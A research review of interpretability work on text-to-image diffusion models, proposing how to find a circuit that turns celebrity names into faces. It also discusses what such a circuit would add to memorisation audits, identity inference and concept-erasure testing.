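A denoiser trained with CLIP also took the relation mainly from the second shape word. The table shows how often each of the largest models got the relation right when the researchers added "the" before the second object, a wording that did not appear in the training captions.

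| Text encoder | Normal caption | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position codes | 84% | 86% |
| Random vectors without position codes | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues attribute T5's drop to its circuit taking both the object and the relation from one word. Adding "the" shifts that word's vector in a direction the denoiser decodes as a different relation. But the CLIP version also relies on the object words and shows no such drop, so this kind of circuit is not always fragile.

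Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore use different circuits, and the text encoder may determine which one a model learns. For Foster, the denoiser might get information about her face from the tokens of her name in one model and from a later word in another.

There is little evidence yet that such clean circuits exist in large models. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, an existing model trained on ordinary pictures. It handled only eight of 30 object pairs reasonably well. For its best prompt, about a dog to the left of a human, the relation word mattered most, but nouns also carried some of the information. They used the model's weights to identify three promising heads.

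### Tracing features through FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits of features, instead of heads, in a much larger model, the distilled FLUX.1-schnell. It used transcoders to find the features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. This replaces the MLP's calculation with a sum of a few features, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects a later one.

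To find out what activates a chosen feature, such as one for cat eyes, the method fixes the prompt and the denoising step. It also holds the attention weights at the values they had in that run. An earlier feature $i$ then contributes

$$
A_i=z_i\,(g_i\cdot f_i),
$$

where $z_i$ is its activation, $f_i$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $g_i$ measures how much the chosen feature's input responds to a change there. Because everything else is fixed, the contributions add up exactly to the chosen feature's input, apart from a constant. The method follows the strongest contributions backwards and discards weak ones. One graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

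The graphs show that the prompt matters most in the early denoising steps. Sources in the text stream supplied, on average, 90 per cent of the influence on 20 chosen image features at the first of four steps and 5 per cent at the last. In FLUX.1-dev the text's share fell from 78 to 6 per cent, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it was still 36 per cent at a comparable late stage. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

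If names work like this in FLUX.1, the details of a face that form late must mostly depend on information that has already moved into the image stream. A search that followed only the text tokens through the later steps would miss that information.

Another experiment separated an object from its associations. Some features responded to the words "baseball bat", and others to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the first group often replaced or removed the bat. Human raters judged that suppressing the second group left a plain wooden stick in 87.5 per cent of the pictures. The figure was only 37.5 per cent when a vision-language model did the rating, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. By analogy, features that respond to Foster's films or profession, but not to her name, might contribute to her likeness.

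One text feature in the middle layers responds to personal names in any context. The prompts that activate it most include the names of Jeff Bridges and the baseball player Matt Wieters. Mazur and colleagues did not test it on the names of people who aren't famous, so it may respond to names in general, to famous names, or to something else these prompts share. They also found image features for noses and for moustaches and beards, but did not trace a path from a name to any of them.

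The graphs also leave out a lot. They cover 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues traced 46 per cent of the input to image features back to sources they could identify as features, while 30 per cent came from errors in the approximation. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information moved from "Foster" to a patch of the face but not why the patch attended to that word.

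### Faces without names

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, reports circuits for faces in a model with 262 million parameters. The model has no text encoder. It takes only a noisy 64 by 64 pixel image and the step number, so it cannot be prompted with a person's name. Roy trained it on 2,000 synthetic faces and 2,000 photos from CelebA, and did not test whether it had learned to recognise any individual.

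The evidence for circuits is weak too. Roy infers the roles of attention heads, such as edge detection and "semantic understanding", largely from how concentrated their attention is. But a head that attends to a few places could be doing many things, and Roy acknowledges that the ablations tested groups of layers, not individual heads. Removing the middle layers raised the prediction error by 154 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the first layers. This locates a bottleneck that most of the model's information has to pass through, but doesn't show what any component there contributes to a face.

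The main difference Roy reports between real and synthetic faces also disappears when Roy repeats the training. A measure of circuit complexity was on average 1.01 times as high for real faces as for synthetic ones, but the ratio varied from 0.82 to 1.15 across five training runs, and its confidence interval includes 1. Roy leaves text-to-image models to future work.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a circuit for recognising specific people in any image generator, so the nearest precedent for recognising names comes from language models.

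### Known names in language models

Similarly, when someone asks a language model about a person, the model may have learned facts about that person or may have only the name's associations to draw on. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that separate the athletes, films and other entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't.

By changing these directions, the researchers could make the model refuse to answer questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. This link between the directions and the components they influence is the start of a circuit.

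Anthropic found a related mechanism in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. By default the model declines to answer, but features for known entities suppress this default. When they do so by mistake, the model may make up an answer.

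Language models also have features for particular people. In an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature for the chemist Rosalind Franklin, along with features for many cities, chemical elements and other subjects. Such features can respond to pictures of their subject and to its name or description in several languages.

An image generator might likewise have a familiarity signal shared by everyone it can draw, or only separate features for each person. The two hypotheses predict different results:

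- **A general familiarity signal.** Removing it should turn Jodie Foster, Idris Elba and Shakira into generic faces all at once.
- **Separate features for each person.** Removing Foster's should leave Elba's face alone unless the two sets of features overlap.

A model could have both, as language models seem to. The familiarity signal might then control whether the features for a particular person have any effect.

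Image generators may not need a familiarity signal. A chatbot can answer "I don't know" when asked about an unfamiliar person, but an image generator draws a face either way. It could process every name's vector the same way, without a separate check for familiarity.

This objection is weaker than it seems. The sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* were trained on a base model, before the training that turns it into a chatbot, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. The familiarity signal evidently formed while the model was learning to predict text, and later training repurposed it. A denoiser might likewise learn how much to rely on a name, because a familiar name predicts much more about the picture than an unfamiliar one.

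The precedent may apply directly to the text encoders of the newest generators, since encoders such as Qwen3-VL are themselves language models. But finding features for known names in the encoder would not show that the denoiser uses them.

### How much do circuits depend on the examples?

Rare tokens in invented names could mislead a circuit search as well as a linear probe. Makou and colleagues tested whether rarity alone changes the circuit that a discovery method finds. In their task, a language model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They varied only the tokens, drawing them from four bands of frequency in the training data, with a mixed sample as a control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models, producing 75 circuits.

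The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same job, so the differences between bands do not necessarily mean that the models process common and rare words by different mechanisms.

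Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If information can take several routes, the search has to keep one and discard the rest, and small differences between examples can change which one it keeps. They also trained small models in which two rules did use different components, and their tests detected the difference. So the negative result probably isn't just a failure of the method, although the method could have missed very small effects or differences between features inside a component.

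Finding one circuit for famous names and another for invented names in an image generator would therefore not prove that recognition and fabrication work differently. The test is to swap the circuits and see whether the one found with invented names can also produce Foster's likeness. If it can, the two circuits are probably versions of the same mechanism.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on a few examples. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs any discovery method on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If the votes are too mixed to include or exclude it, the method leaves it undecided. With high confidence, the decisions then stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

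$$
r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor
$$

examples. The reasoning is that $r$ edited examples can affect only the runs that keep at least one of them. All $r$ disappear from a share $p^r$ of the runs, so the edits can shift the vote by at most $1-p^r$. As long as this is no more than $\tau-0.5$, the majority stays the same.

The guarantee requires a lot of deletion. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, it covers five changes, but with $p=0.5$ it covers none. At $p=0.9$, a typical run would keep only about ten names from a list of 100 celebrities, and the discovery method would have to find something useful from those ten.

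Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2. The certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 80 per cent fewer components, though these two maximums may come from different tests. In a circuit for "African crocodile", for example, the method dropped a neuron that responded to birds and kept one that responded to teeth.

A stable circuit can still include components that don't recognise specific people. If nearly all the famous names on a list belong to film stars and the invented names don't suggest any profession, a component that adds red-carpet lighting could appear in almost every run. Replacing five of the names would not remove it, and the certified circuit would include it along with the components that draw the faces.

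## How would one search for an identity recognition circuit?

Nobody has run the experiment proposed here. It combines methods from the studies of celebrities, copied images and spatial relations with a few from work on language models. The thresholds and likeness scores in the examples are illustrative.

Makou and colleagues describe how researchers usually find a circuit by hand. The researchers choose something the model does well, decide what counts as a component, intervene to find the important components and connections, work out what each one does, and test the resulting circuit. In practice, they go back and forth between intervening and interpreting until the circuit stops changing.

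### Choosing the model and the names

The search needs a model that can reproduce the faces of many real people. SDXL-Base is the safest choice because it reproduced more faces than the other three models that Alper and colleagues tested. Its text vectors also stay the same from block to block, which makes each block's input easier to control than in FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is much smaller and would make a good second test, but the researcher would first have to measure which faces it can reproduce.

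She then picks 150 people with a high reference similarity, sets 50 of them aside for the final test, and drops anyone whose name makes the model copy a training photo. Some names will score well by luck when the score comes from only four pictures, so she should choose the names with one set of seeds and run the experiment with another.

The perturbed names need to be matched to the originals more carefully than in NAMESAKES, which matched them by spelling alone. For example, it changed "Whitney Blake" to "Whitley Blaže", which the model could associate with a different origin and which probably splits into more tokens.

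Paired prompts need the same number of tokens because patching copies a vector from one position to the same position in another run. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the format and length of its paired prompts the same for this reason. Suppose "Foster" is one token and "Fuster" is two. Every token after the surname then shifts by one position, and a patch just after "Foster" would put the vector for an end marker where the vector for the second half of "Fuster" should be.

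To avoid both problems, the researcher could make up 20 names per person with the right number of tokens and generate a few faces for each name. A classifier would estimate the apparent gender, age and origin of the faces, and she would keep the name whose faces best match the real person on these traits. This matches names by the faces the model generates for them, which may differ from the faces a human annotator would expect. The classifier will make mistakes, so she should look at the pictures too.

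She should also pair each person with a similar celebrity, such as Jodie Foster with Michelle Pfeiffer, if the model can draw both. Both names are familiar, so any general familiarity signal should be similar in both runs. A component that matters when she swaps Foster and Fuster, but not when she swaps Foster and Pfeiffer, might carry that signal.

### Choosing a measure of likeness

Reference similarity measures the likeness directly, but a single photo also fixes the person's age, expression and lighting, which adds noise. Shivam and colleagues compared faces with the model's own unedited pictures, which removes some of the noise and requires no photo. However, if the model always draws the same wrong woman for a name, any component that helps draw her will score well.

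The researcher can use both. She would use reference similarity, measured against several photos from different years, to choose who enters the experiment and to check whether the finished circuit produces their faces. During the search, she would compare each face with the average embedding of 20 Foster pictures from other seeds, because two pictures from the same seed often share a pose and lighting, which can raise the similarity by itself.

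A search over hundreds of components might also find some that change ArcFace's score without changing what people see. Checking the main results with another face recognition network and with human raters would guard against this. When Alper and colleagues replaced ArcFace with FaceNet, their two scores explained 49 per cent of the variation in reference similarity for SDXL-Base, down from 58 per cent.

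Some pictures will contain no detectable face. With the SDXL models, this happened in 5.6 to 6.6 per cent of pictures for perturbed names and less than 1.8 per cent for real names. Alper and colleagues excluded both names in a pair if any picture for either name had no detectable face. That works for a survey, but it is less suitable for a patching experiment, where the intervention itself may destroy the face.

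Suppose the normal similarity is 0.60, and switching off a head leaves 60 of 100 faces unchanged but turns the other 40 into blurs. If the researcher drops the blurs, the average is still 0.60 and the head seems to do nothing. If she gives each blur the perturbed name's score of 0.10, the average falls to 0.40 and the head seems to contribute to the likeness. Both readings are wrong, because the head helps draw faces in general. She should report the detection rate with both averages, and treat a head as specific to identity only if the similarity falls while the detection rate stays about the same.

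### Scoring a patch

Suppose the similarity to the model's typical Foster is 0.60 with her real name and 0.10 with the perturbed name. The researcher copies one head's output from the Foster run into the Fuster run and gets 0.40. The share of the likeness that this restores is

$$
\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.60-0.10}=0.6,
$$

or 60 per cent. She then copies the head's output the other way, from the Fuster run into the Foster run, and the similarity drops only from 0.60 to 0.50, a loss of 20 per cent. This head can supply most of the likeness, but the model can largely do without it, probably because other heads carry the same information.

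Averaging these percentages over people can mislead. For someone the model barely knows, the scores might be 0.15 for the real name, 0.10 for the perturbed name and 0.20 for the patched run, which gives 200 per cent. Averaging that with the first person's 60 per cent gives 130 per cent. Adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing is better, and gives 0.40/0.55, or 73 per cent.

A high score also needs a baseline. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, requires a patch to beat two controls: copying the same heads from a prompt with the same structure but different content, and copying an equal number of random heads. For faces, the researcher could copy the head's output from Pfeiffer's run and check that it does not make Fuster look like Foster.

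Patching random attention heads can have a surprisingly large effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied a language model that followed hints in the prompt. Patching three heads that read the hint reversed the hint's effect on 17 of 76 answers, while patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed it on 10.

### Counting the images

SDXL has many more heads than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so suppose that a first search over whole blocks leaves 384 candidates. Patching each of them for 100 pairs of names with four seeds takes

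$$
384\times100\times4=153{,}600
$$

images. At 30 denoising steps each, that is about 4.6 million steps, and guidance doubles the number of times the denoiser has to run. Zheng reports about 10.3 seconds per image for 28 steps of FLUX.1-dev with a face adapter. At that speed, the patching would take 18 days on one machine. A distilled four-step version took 1.7 seconds per image, which would cut the time to three days.

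This covers patching in only one direction, with each head patched at all 30 steps together. Finding out when each head matters would require a separate image for each step.

A rough first pass would cut the number of images to 15 per cent of the original. Testing all 384 heads on 20 pairs with one seed takes 7,680 images, and running the full test on the best 40 heads takes another 16,000. The first pass could miss heads that can substitute for each other.

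### Gradients through the denoising loop

Attribution patching would use gradients to estimate the effect of every head at once. The gradient passes back through a language model once, but in an image generator it has to travel from the face score through the face recognition network, the decoder, and every denoising step after the one the researcher is studying.

Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, explain why this is expensive. Take a simple sampler in which each of $N$ steps subtracts $1/N$ of the denoiser's output $u$, and count the steps down from the noise $x_N$ to the finished latent $x_0$. For a face score $m$ and a head with activation $a$ at step $i$, the gradient is

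$$
\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}=-\frac1N\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_0}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\frac{\partial x_{j-1}}{\partial x_j}\right)\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a}.
$$

The product contains one factor for each later step. To calculate it, the program normally has to keep the activations from all those steps in memory. Multiplying so many factors can also make the gradient explode or shrink to almost nothing.

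*DITTO* (2024), which adjusts a music generator, solves the memory problem by keeping only the small noisy latents between steps and recalculating the rest when the backward pass needs it. This doubles the number of times the denoiser runs but doesn't change the gradient.

Other methods shorten the gradient's path. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) found that fine-tuning worked better when the gradient passed through only the last few steps. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video model, got better results with four steps than with one, though peak memory rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes. It also warns that the shortened gradient is biased.

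That bias matters more in a circuit search than in fine-tuning, where a gradient is good enough if it improves the pictures. In a circuit search, the gradient must rank the heads correctly, and a gradient through only the last four steps leaves out the effect of anything a head did in earlier steps.

Dou and colleagues propose a shortcut that can start at any step and cuts computation by about 90 per cent. It does this by leaving out the product in the formula, which accounts for how later steps respond to a change. Zhang and Wang traced most of attribution patching's error to responses of this kind, so the shortcut could make a weak estimate worse.

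The researcher could also avoid most of the loop by estimating the finished picture from a single step. If the noisy latent $z_t$ consists of $\alpha_t$ parts image and $\sigma_t$ parts noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, the estimate is

$$
\hat x_0=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.
$$

Any error in $\hat\epsilon$ is multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, which is about 10 near the start of denoising, with $\alpha_t=0.1$, and about 0.14 near the end, with $\alpha_t=0.99$. The early estimates are too noisy for a face recognition network trained on realistic photos, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PuLID*, a method for putting a user's face into generated pictures. *IdentiFace* (2026), which generates suspects' faces for criminal investigations, therefore calculates its face score only in roughly the last fifth of denoising. A circuit search limited to that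 period could miss the heads that first bring in information from the name.

Guo and colleagues solve this by generating a complete picture with a distilled four-step model. The same approach would work with SDXL-Turbo, because the gradient through four steps is practical to compute and the face is clear enough to score. However, the researcher would lose most of the information about timing, and the four seeds would give less varied tests because the model is distilled.

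The SDXL-Turbo results may also apply to SDXL-Base. Surkov and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on SDXL-Turbo with a single denoising step, and the features also worked with four steps and in SDXL-Base without further training. Nobody has tested whether the heads that matter for faces carry over. The best plan is probably to rank the heads by gradient in SDXL-Turbo and then patch the top 40 in SDXL-Base.

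### From the text encoder to single connections

The search starts with the text encoder's output, because all the denoiser's information about the name comes through it. The researcher runs the Fuster prompt but replaces the vectors at the name with Foster's. She then also replaces those at the end marker, then the padding, and finally the summary vector. Replacing all of them makes the run identical to the Foster run, so if this restores less than 100 per cent of the likeness, the code has a bug. If replacing the name's vectors alone restores 60 per cent, a search limited to those positions would miss the rest. She can then patch the encoder's layers to find where the difference between the names arises.

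The next step is to test the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL's denoiser. Giving Foster's text vectors to one block shows whether the name can have its effect there, and copying that block's output shows whether the likeness passes through it. Each test takes 4,400 images. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that restoring a single layer had little effect, and restored several neighbouring layers together instead. The researcher should try groups of two or three blocks for the same reason.

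Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the patch belongs in the run with the prompt. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature to both runs made the effects work against each other, so they added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

Attention maps can help shortlist heads within the best blocks. Wang and colleagues sorted text and image tokens into categories, such as relation words and the area of the first object, and averaged the attention between categories. This let them search more than 10 million attention maps for heads that link particular kinds of token. For faces, the text categories could be the first name, surname and padding, and the image categories could be the eyes, mouth, hair and background.

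Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) rank heads differently in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*. They generated 2,100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked which of 34 broad concepts each head responded to most strongly at each step. They then tested the ranking by weakening one more head at a time. In one example, a copper object lost its copper look after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, they had to weaken 71 before the copper look disappeared.

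The same test would work for identity. The researcher would rank the heads by their patching scores, weaken them in that order while the model generates images of other people, and plot how quickly the likeness disappears. Weakening the heads in random orders would provide a baseline. Park and colleagues warn that a head with little relevance to one concept may be important for another, so weakening it can change a picture a lot even when the likeness survives.

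To look below the level of heads, she would train sparse autoencoders on the best blocks, using pictures of named people. The autoencoders would produce too many features for her to patch them all, so she would have to use gradients to choose a shortlist. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot control models, calls intervening directly on features prohibitive.

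After narrowing down the heads, the researcher tests the connections between them. If 20 heads remain, there are at most 190 pairs to test. For each pair, she changes only what the earlier head contributes to the later head's input. She can also use Wang and colleagues' injection test. The remaining circuit must then pass the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Available software

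DreamReader, by Prakash and colleagues, already supports much of this. Its localisation workflow lets a user specify which components to change, how and how strongly to change them, and at which denoising steps. It then ranks the components by their effect. DreamReader also saves the seeds, model version and exact intervention for every run, and it can train sparse autoencoders. Its standard measures include CLIP similarity and LPIPS, which compares whole pictures, but not face similarity, so a researcher would have to add ArcFace.

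Prakash and colleagues compare it with two popular alternatives, TransformerLens, which is for language models, and NNsight, which also works with diffusion models but leaves users to write more of the experiment themselves. Surkov and colleagues' SDLens library is narrower, since they built it to save and change activations in SDXL Turbo. Alper and colleagues have released the NAMESAKES code and data for non-commercial use.

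### New people and new prompts

The main test uses the 50 people the researcher set aside. If the model has a general mechanism for turning names into faces, the heads she found with the first 100 people should also restore the likenesses of these 50. Features may not transfer, because one that represents Foster should not help restore Idris Elba's likeness.

The best location could also vary with the subject. In a small demonstration, Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo. It worked best in the up blocks for Jack Sparrow, but in the down blocks for the cartoon lion Simba.

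Easier tests change the seed or the wording of the prompt, for example by asking for a pencil drawing, a profile view or "the actor Jodie Foster". Extra words are worth including because a single "the" disrupted the small model that Wang and colleagues trained with T5.

Prompts that describe a person without naming them can test whether the circuit depends on the name. If "the actress who played Clarice Starling" makes the model draw Jodie Foster, switching off the circuit should remove her from that picture too. If she still appears, the circuit only links her name to her appearance.

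Names shared by different people help to separate the components that process a name from those that draw a face. A head that responds equally to Jodie Foster and the architect Norman Foster is probably responding to the surname. Adding a profession to a prompt for "Michael Jordan" should change the face but leave most of the name processing the same. It also helps to test two names for one person. "Thandiwe Newton" and "Thandie Newton" should lead to the same later components, even if the earlier ones differ.

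### Rival explanations

A component can pass the patching test even if it plays no role in recognising a person. The table lists the most likely reasons and a control for each.

| Rival explanation | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General image quality | All convincing faces depend on the component | Switch it off for invented names too; those faces should stay clear and detectable |
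| Hair and clothing | A familiar hairstyle or costume raises the score | Specify both in the prompt for both names, and score a tight crop of the face |
| Demographic cues | The patch carries only gender, age or origin | Use matched invented names, and copy from a similar celebrity |
| Name spelling | The component responds to common tokens or letter patterns | Use several invented names per person, as well as shuffled real names |
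| Fame | The component registers a familiar name but supplies no face | Include equally famous people whom the model draws badly |

The control for fame should be easy to set up, since fame only loosely predicts how good a likeness the model produces, and SDXL-Base probably draws many well-known people poorly. If an attention head responds to them as strongly as it does to Foster, it is more likely to signal familiarity than to encode her face. The researcher may want to keep such a head in the circuit but describe its role differently.

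### Results that would count against a compact circuit

The researcher should decide what "compact" means before she starts. She might require that 10 per cent of the heads restore at least 80 per cent of the likeness for the 50 new people, and that the same number of random heads from the same layers restore less than 20 per cent. The test on new people is needed because chance alone could produce a list of heads. If useless heads pass a test 5 per cent of the time, about 19 out of 384 would pass.

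The clearest evidence against a compact circuit would be a likeness that fades gradually as the heads are weakened one at a time, and no faster in ranked order than in random order. This would mean the information is spread across many heads. Alternatively, a few heads may be enough for each person, but the heads may differ from person to person. The model would then have many small circuits for individual people and no shared circuit for recognition.

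A compact set of heads might also carry any face, known or not. The researcher can test this by copying the heads' outputs from a "Jolie Fuster" run into a run with another invented name, using the same seed. If the face from the Fuster run appears as reliably as Foster's did, the heads pass on whatever face the text vectors specify. The difference between a real and an invented name would then lie in the text vectors, or in how other parts of the denoiser respond to them.

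Failing to find a compact circuit of attention heads would not rule out a compact circuit of features, because one head can carry information about many people at once. But if a search over features also failed, using sparse autoencoders that reconstruct faces well enough to preserve the likeness, it would be hard to argue that the model has a compact circuit.

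## What would an identity circuit add to a memorisation audit?

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in SDXL that passes all of these tests. Jodie Foster's lawyer would want to know whether the model can draw her, whether the developer used her photos and whether the developer has removed her from the model, if she asked. He would have little interest in which attention heads the circuit contains. A regulator might also ask how many other people the model can draw. A memorisation audit, which checks what a model has kept from its training data, needs different evidence for each of these questions.

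| Question | What current tests need | What a circuit could add |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model draw this person? | Her name and a few generated images, preferably also a photo | A second measurement where the images are hard to interpret |
| Did the developer train on photos of her? | The training data, or the model's weights and several photos of her | Very little |
| Has the developer removed her? | Prompts that name or describe her, tests of the denoiser itself, and preferably the original model | A check on whether the components that drew her still can |
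| Which people can the model draw? | A list of names and several images per name | A faster first pass through the list |

Alper and colleagues address the first question using only generated images, but they advise against treating their result as conclusive for any one name. A measurement inside the network would not depend on how much the images vary between seeds, so it could help most with distilled models, where their test is weaker.

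### Were her photos in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular image. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Vora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to identity inference, which tests whether the training data included any photo of a given person. That person doesn't need to know which of their photos a company collected.

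The method covers parts of each photo she provides, adds noise, and lets the model restore the picture. It measures the error at every denoising step. If $\mu_E$ is the average error and $\sigma_E$ is its variation over the steps, both averaged over her photos, the score is

$$
S=e^{-(\mu_E+\sigma_E)} .
$$

A score of 0.5 or more, which means that $\mu_E+\sigma_E$ is at most 0.69, counts as evidence that the developer used photos of her, on the assumption that a model restores faces from its training data more accurately and more consistently. But a sharp, evenly lit portrait may be easy to restore even if the model wasn't trained on photos of that person.

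Vora and colleagues tested this on models they had trained on two collections of face photos, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CelebA. With eight photos per person, a latent diffusion model gave the best results, with 92 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.90 on LFW, and 78 per cent and 0.74 on CelebA.

The CelebA accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The training set included 8,000 of the 10,177 people in CelebA. If the test used the same proportions, always answering "yes" would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The AUC of 0.74 doesn't depend on the split and is clearly better than chance, but it is too low to settle a dispute about one person.

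It is also unclear whether the experiment tested recognition of people or only of particular photos. In one passage, the researchers say they divided the data by image, so one person's photos could be in both the training set and the held-out set. In another, they say that nobody appeared in both. If the second description is right, every CelebA photo of a person in the training set was itself a training photo. The method may then have recognised only those photos, and the result would not show that it works with other photos of the same person.

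The models in this study generate only faces and take no text prompts, so they can't be prompted with a person's name. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers leave a version that doesn't to future work. It may not work as well on SDXL, which was trained on a far larger and more varied dataset.

An identity circuit could not fill this gap. It would show that the model can turn a name into a face, but not where it learned the face. The model might have learned it from paintings or film stills, or from pictures that another company had used to train the text encoder. The absence of a circuit would not show that the developer left her photos out either, since the captions may never have included her name.

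### Ignorance or suppression?

An image service may return a stranger's face for "Casey Wilson" because the model never learned her face or because later training suppressed it. The service may also have a filter that blocks or rewrites prompts with her name.

Checking for a filter doesn't require a circuit, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. Blocking a prompt changes what customers receive without necessarily changing what the network has learned, but it can still affect what evidence is available. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

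It is harder to tell whether a model never learned a person's face or was trained not to draw it, and a circuit could help. Suppose the circuit has an early part, which carries information from the name into the image, and a later part, which uses that information to draw the face. An auditor compares the model before and after the extra training, using the same seeds. If the early part no longer responds normally to "Jodie Foster" after the training, the auditor copies that part's output from the old model into the new one. If Foster's face returns, the later part can probably still draw her, and the training has mainly blocked the path from her name.

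This test could go wrong if the copied activations already describe the face in detail, because then even a model that had never learned Foster's face might draw it. The auditor therefore needs a control model that has certainly not learned the person's face. She could teach an open model a stranger's face, apply the removal method, and use the original model as the control. If the copied activations make the control draw the stranger too, the test can't distinguish a model that has lost the face from one that still stores it but doesn't draw it.

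An auditor will often have only the final model. To investigate Casey Wilson in FLUX.1, the auditor might check whether components that help draw other celebrities also respond to Wilson's name. A strong response would be a reason to suspect suppression, although it might only mean that the name is familiar to the model. A weak response could mean that the model never learned Wilson's likeness, that the likeness was thoroughly removed, or that the circuit works differently for her.

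### Does erasure delete what the model knows?

Developers can use concept erasure, or unlearning, to try to remove a concept from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways this could work. The edited model may steer away from the concept while keeping the knowledge needed to draw it, or it may lose much of that knowledge.

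Researchers tested seven methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in less than 5 per cent of the pictures for every method, so an audit that used only those prompts would have passed all seven. When the researchers searched for other inputs that might bring the concept back, the share ranged from 0.6 to 71 per cent, depending on the method.

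The three most resistant methods stayed below 7 per cent in that search, but they did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in 52 to 60 per cent of their pictures, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for the other four methods. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, found a similar trade-off when they studied removing nudity from the same model. Methods that erased it strongly often made the model worse at counting, placing objects and giving each object the right attributes, while methods that preserved these abilities often erased less robustly. An audit of a removal should therefore also check what else the model has lost.

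An erasure method can pass one demanding test and still fail another. When Lu and colleagues gave the edited models a visual hint of the erased concept, the concept returned in 21 per cent of the pictures for one of the three resistant methods. Hints can also make a model seem to retain more of a concept than it does. In one test, the researchers supplied part of a picture and the models filled in the rest, but the classifier judged the whole picture, including the supplied part.

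Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the concept. Some of the more thorough methods tended to produce one consistent alternative, whereas some of the methods that steer around the concept led to more varied pictures. If the same happens with people, dispersion could be misleading. A model that had lost Foster's face might draw the same wrong woman from every seed and so appear to recognise her, while one that still contained her face but avoided it might draw a different woman each time and appear not to recognise her.

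*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported tests that bypass the text prompt and examine the denoiser directly. The tests could recover erased concepts even when the erasure method was designed to withstand prompts written to get around it. The problem grew with the number of concepts erased.

They trace this to where most methods make their changes. Many edit the text encoder or the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which hold about 2 per cent of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13 per cent in SDXL. Editing these matrices can stop a word from producing a picture of the concept, while the rest of the network can still generate it. This fits *Finding DoRI*, in which memorised training images could still be reproduced after pruning.

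Deng and colleagues propose an erasure method that also changes self-attention, and report that it improves audit scores almost fourfold over the strongest competing method. But their procedure uses signals from the audit, so a model could become better at passing that audit without losing the knowledge to the same degree. Similarly, if developers trained their models to suppress a published identity circuit, low activity in that circuit would no longer be good evidence of removal. An auditor would need a test that the developer had not used.

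Unlike these three studies, *PIU*, by Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, removed people from a model. The model was Arc2Face, which generates images from a face embedding instead of a prompt. The method trains Arc2Face to draw someone else when given the target's embedding. The replacement comes from the researchers' dataset of celebrity photos and has a similarity of about 0.2 to the target. The method changes about 4 per cent of the model's parameters, in the cross-attention layers whose activations best separate one person from another.

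A test that compares the new pictures with photos of the target would count this as a successful removal, even if the model could still draw the target by another route. A request for one real person also now produces the face of another, who may not have agreed to it either. An identity circuit could help show whether a removal method had redirected the name or changed the components that draw the face.

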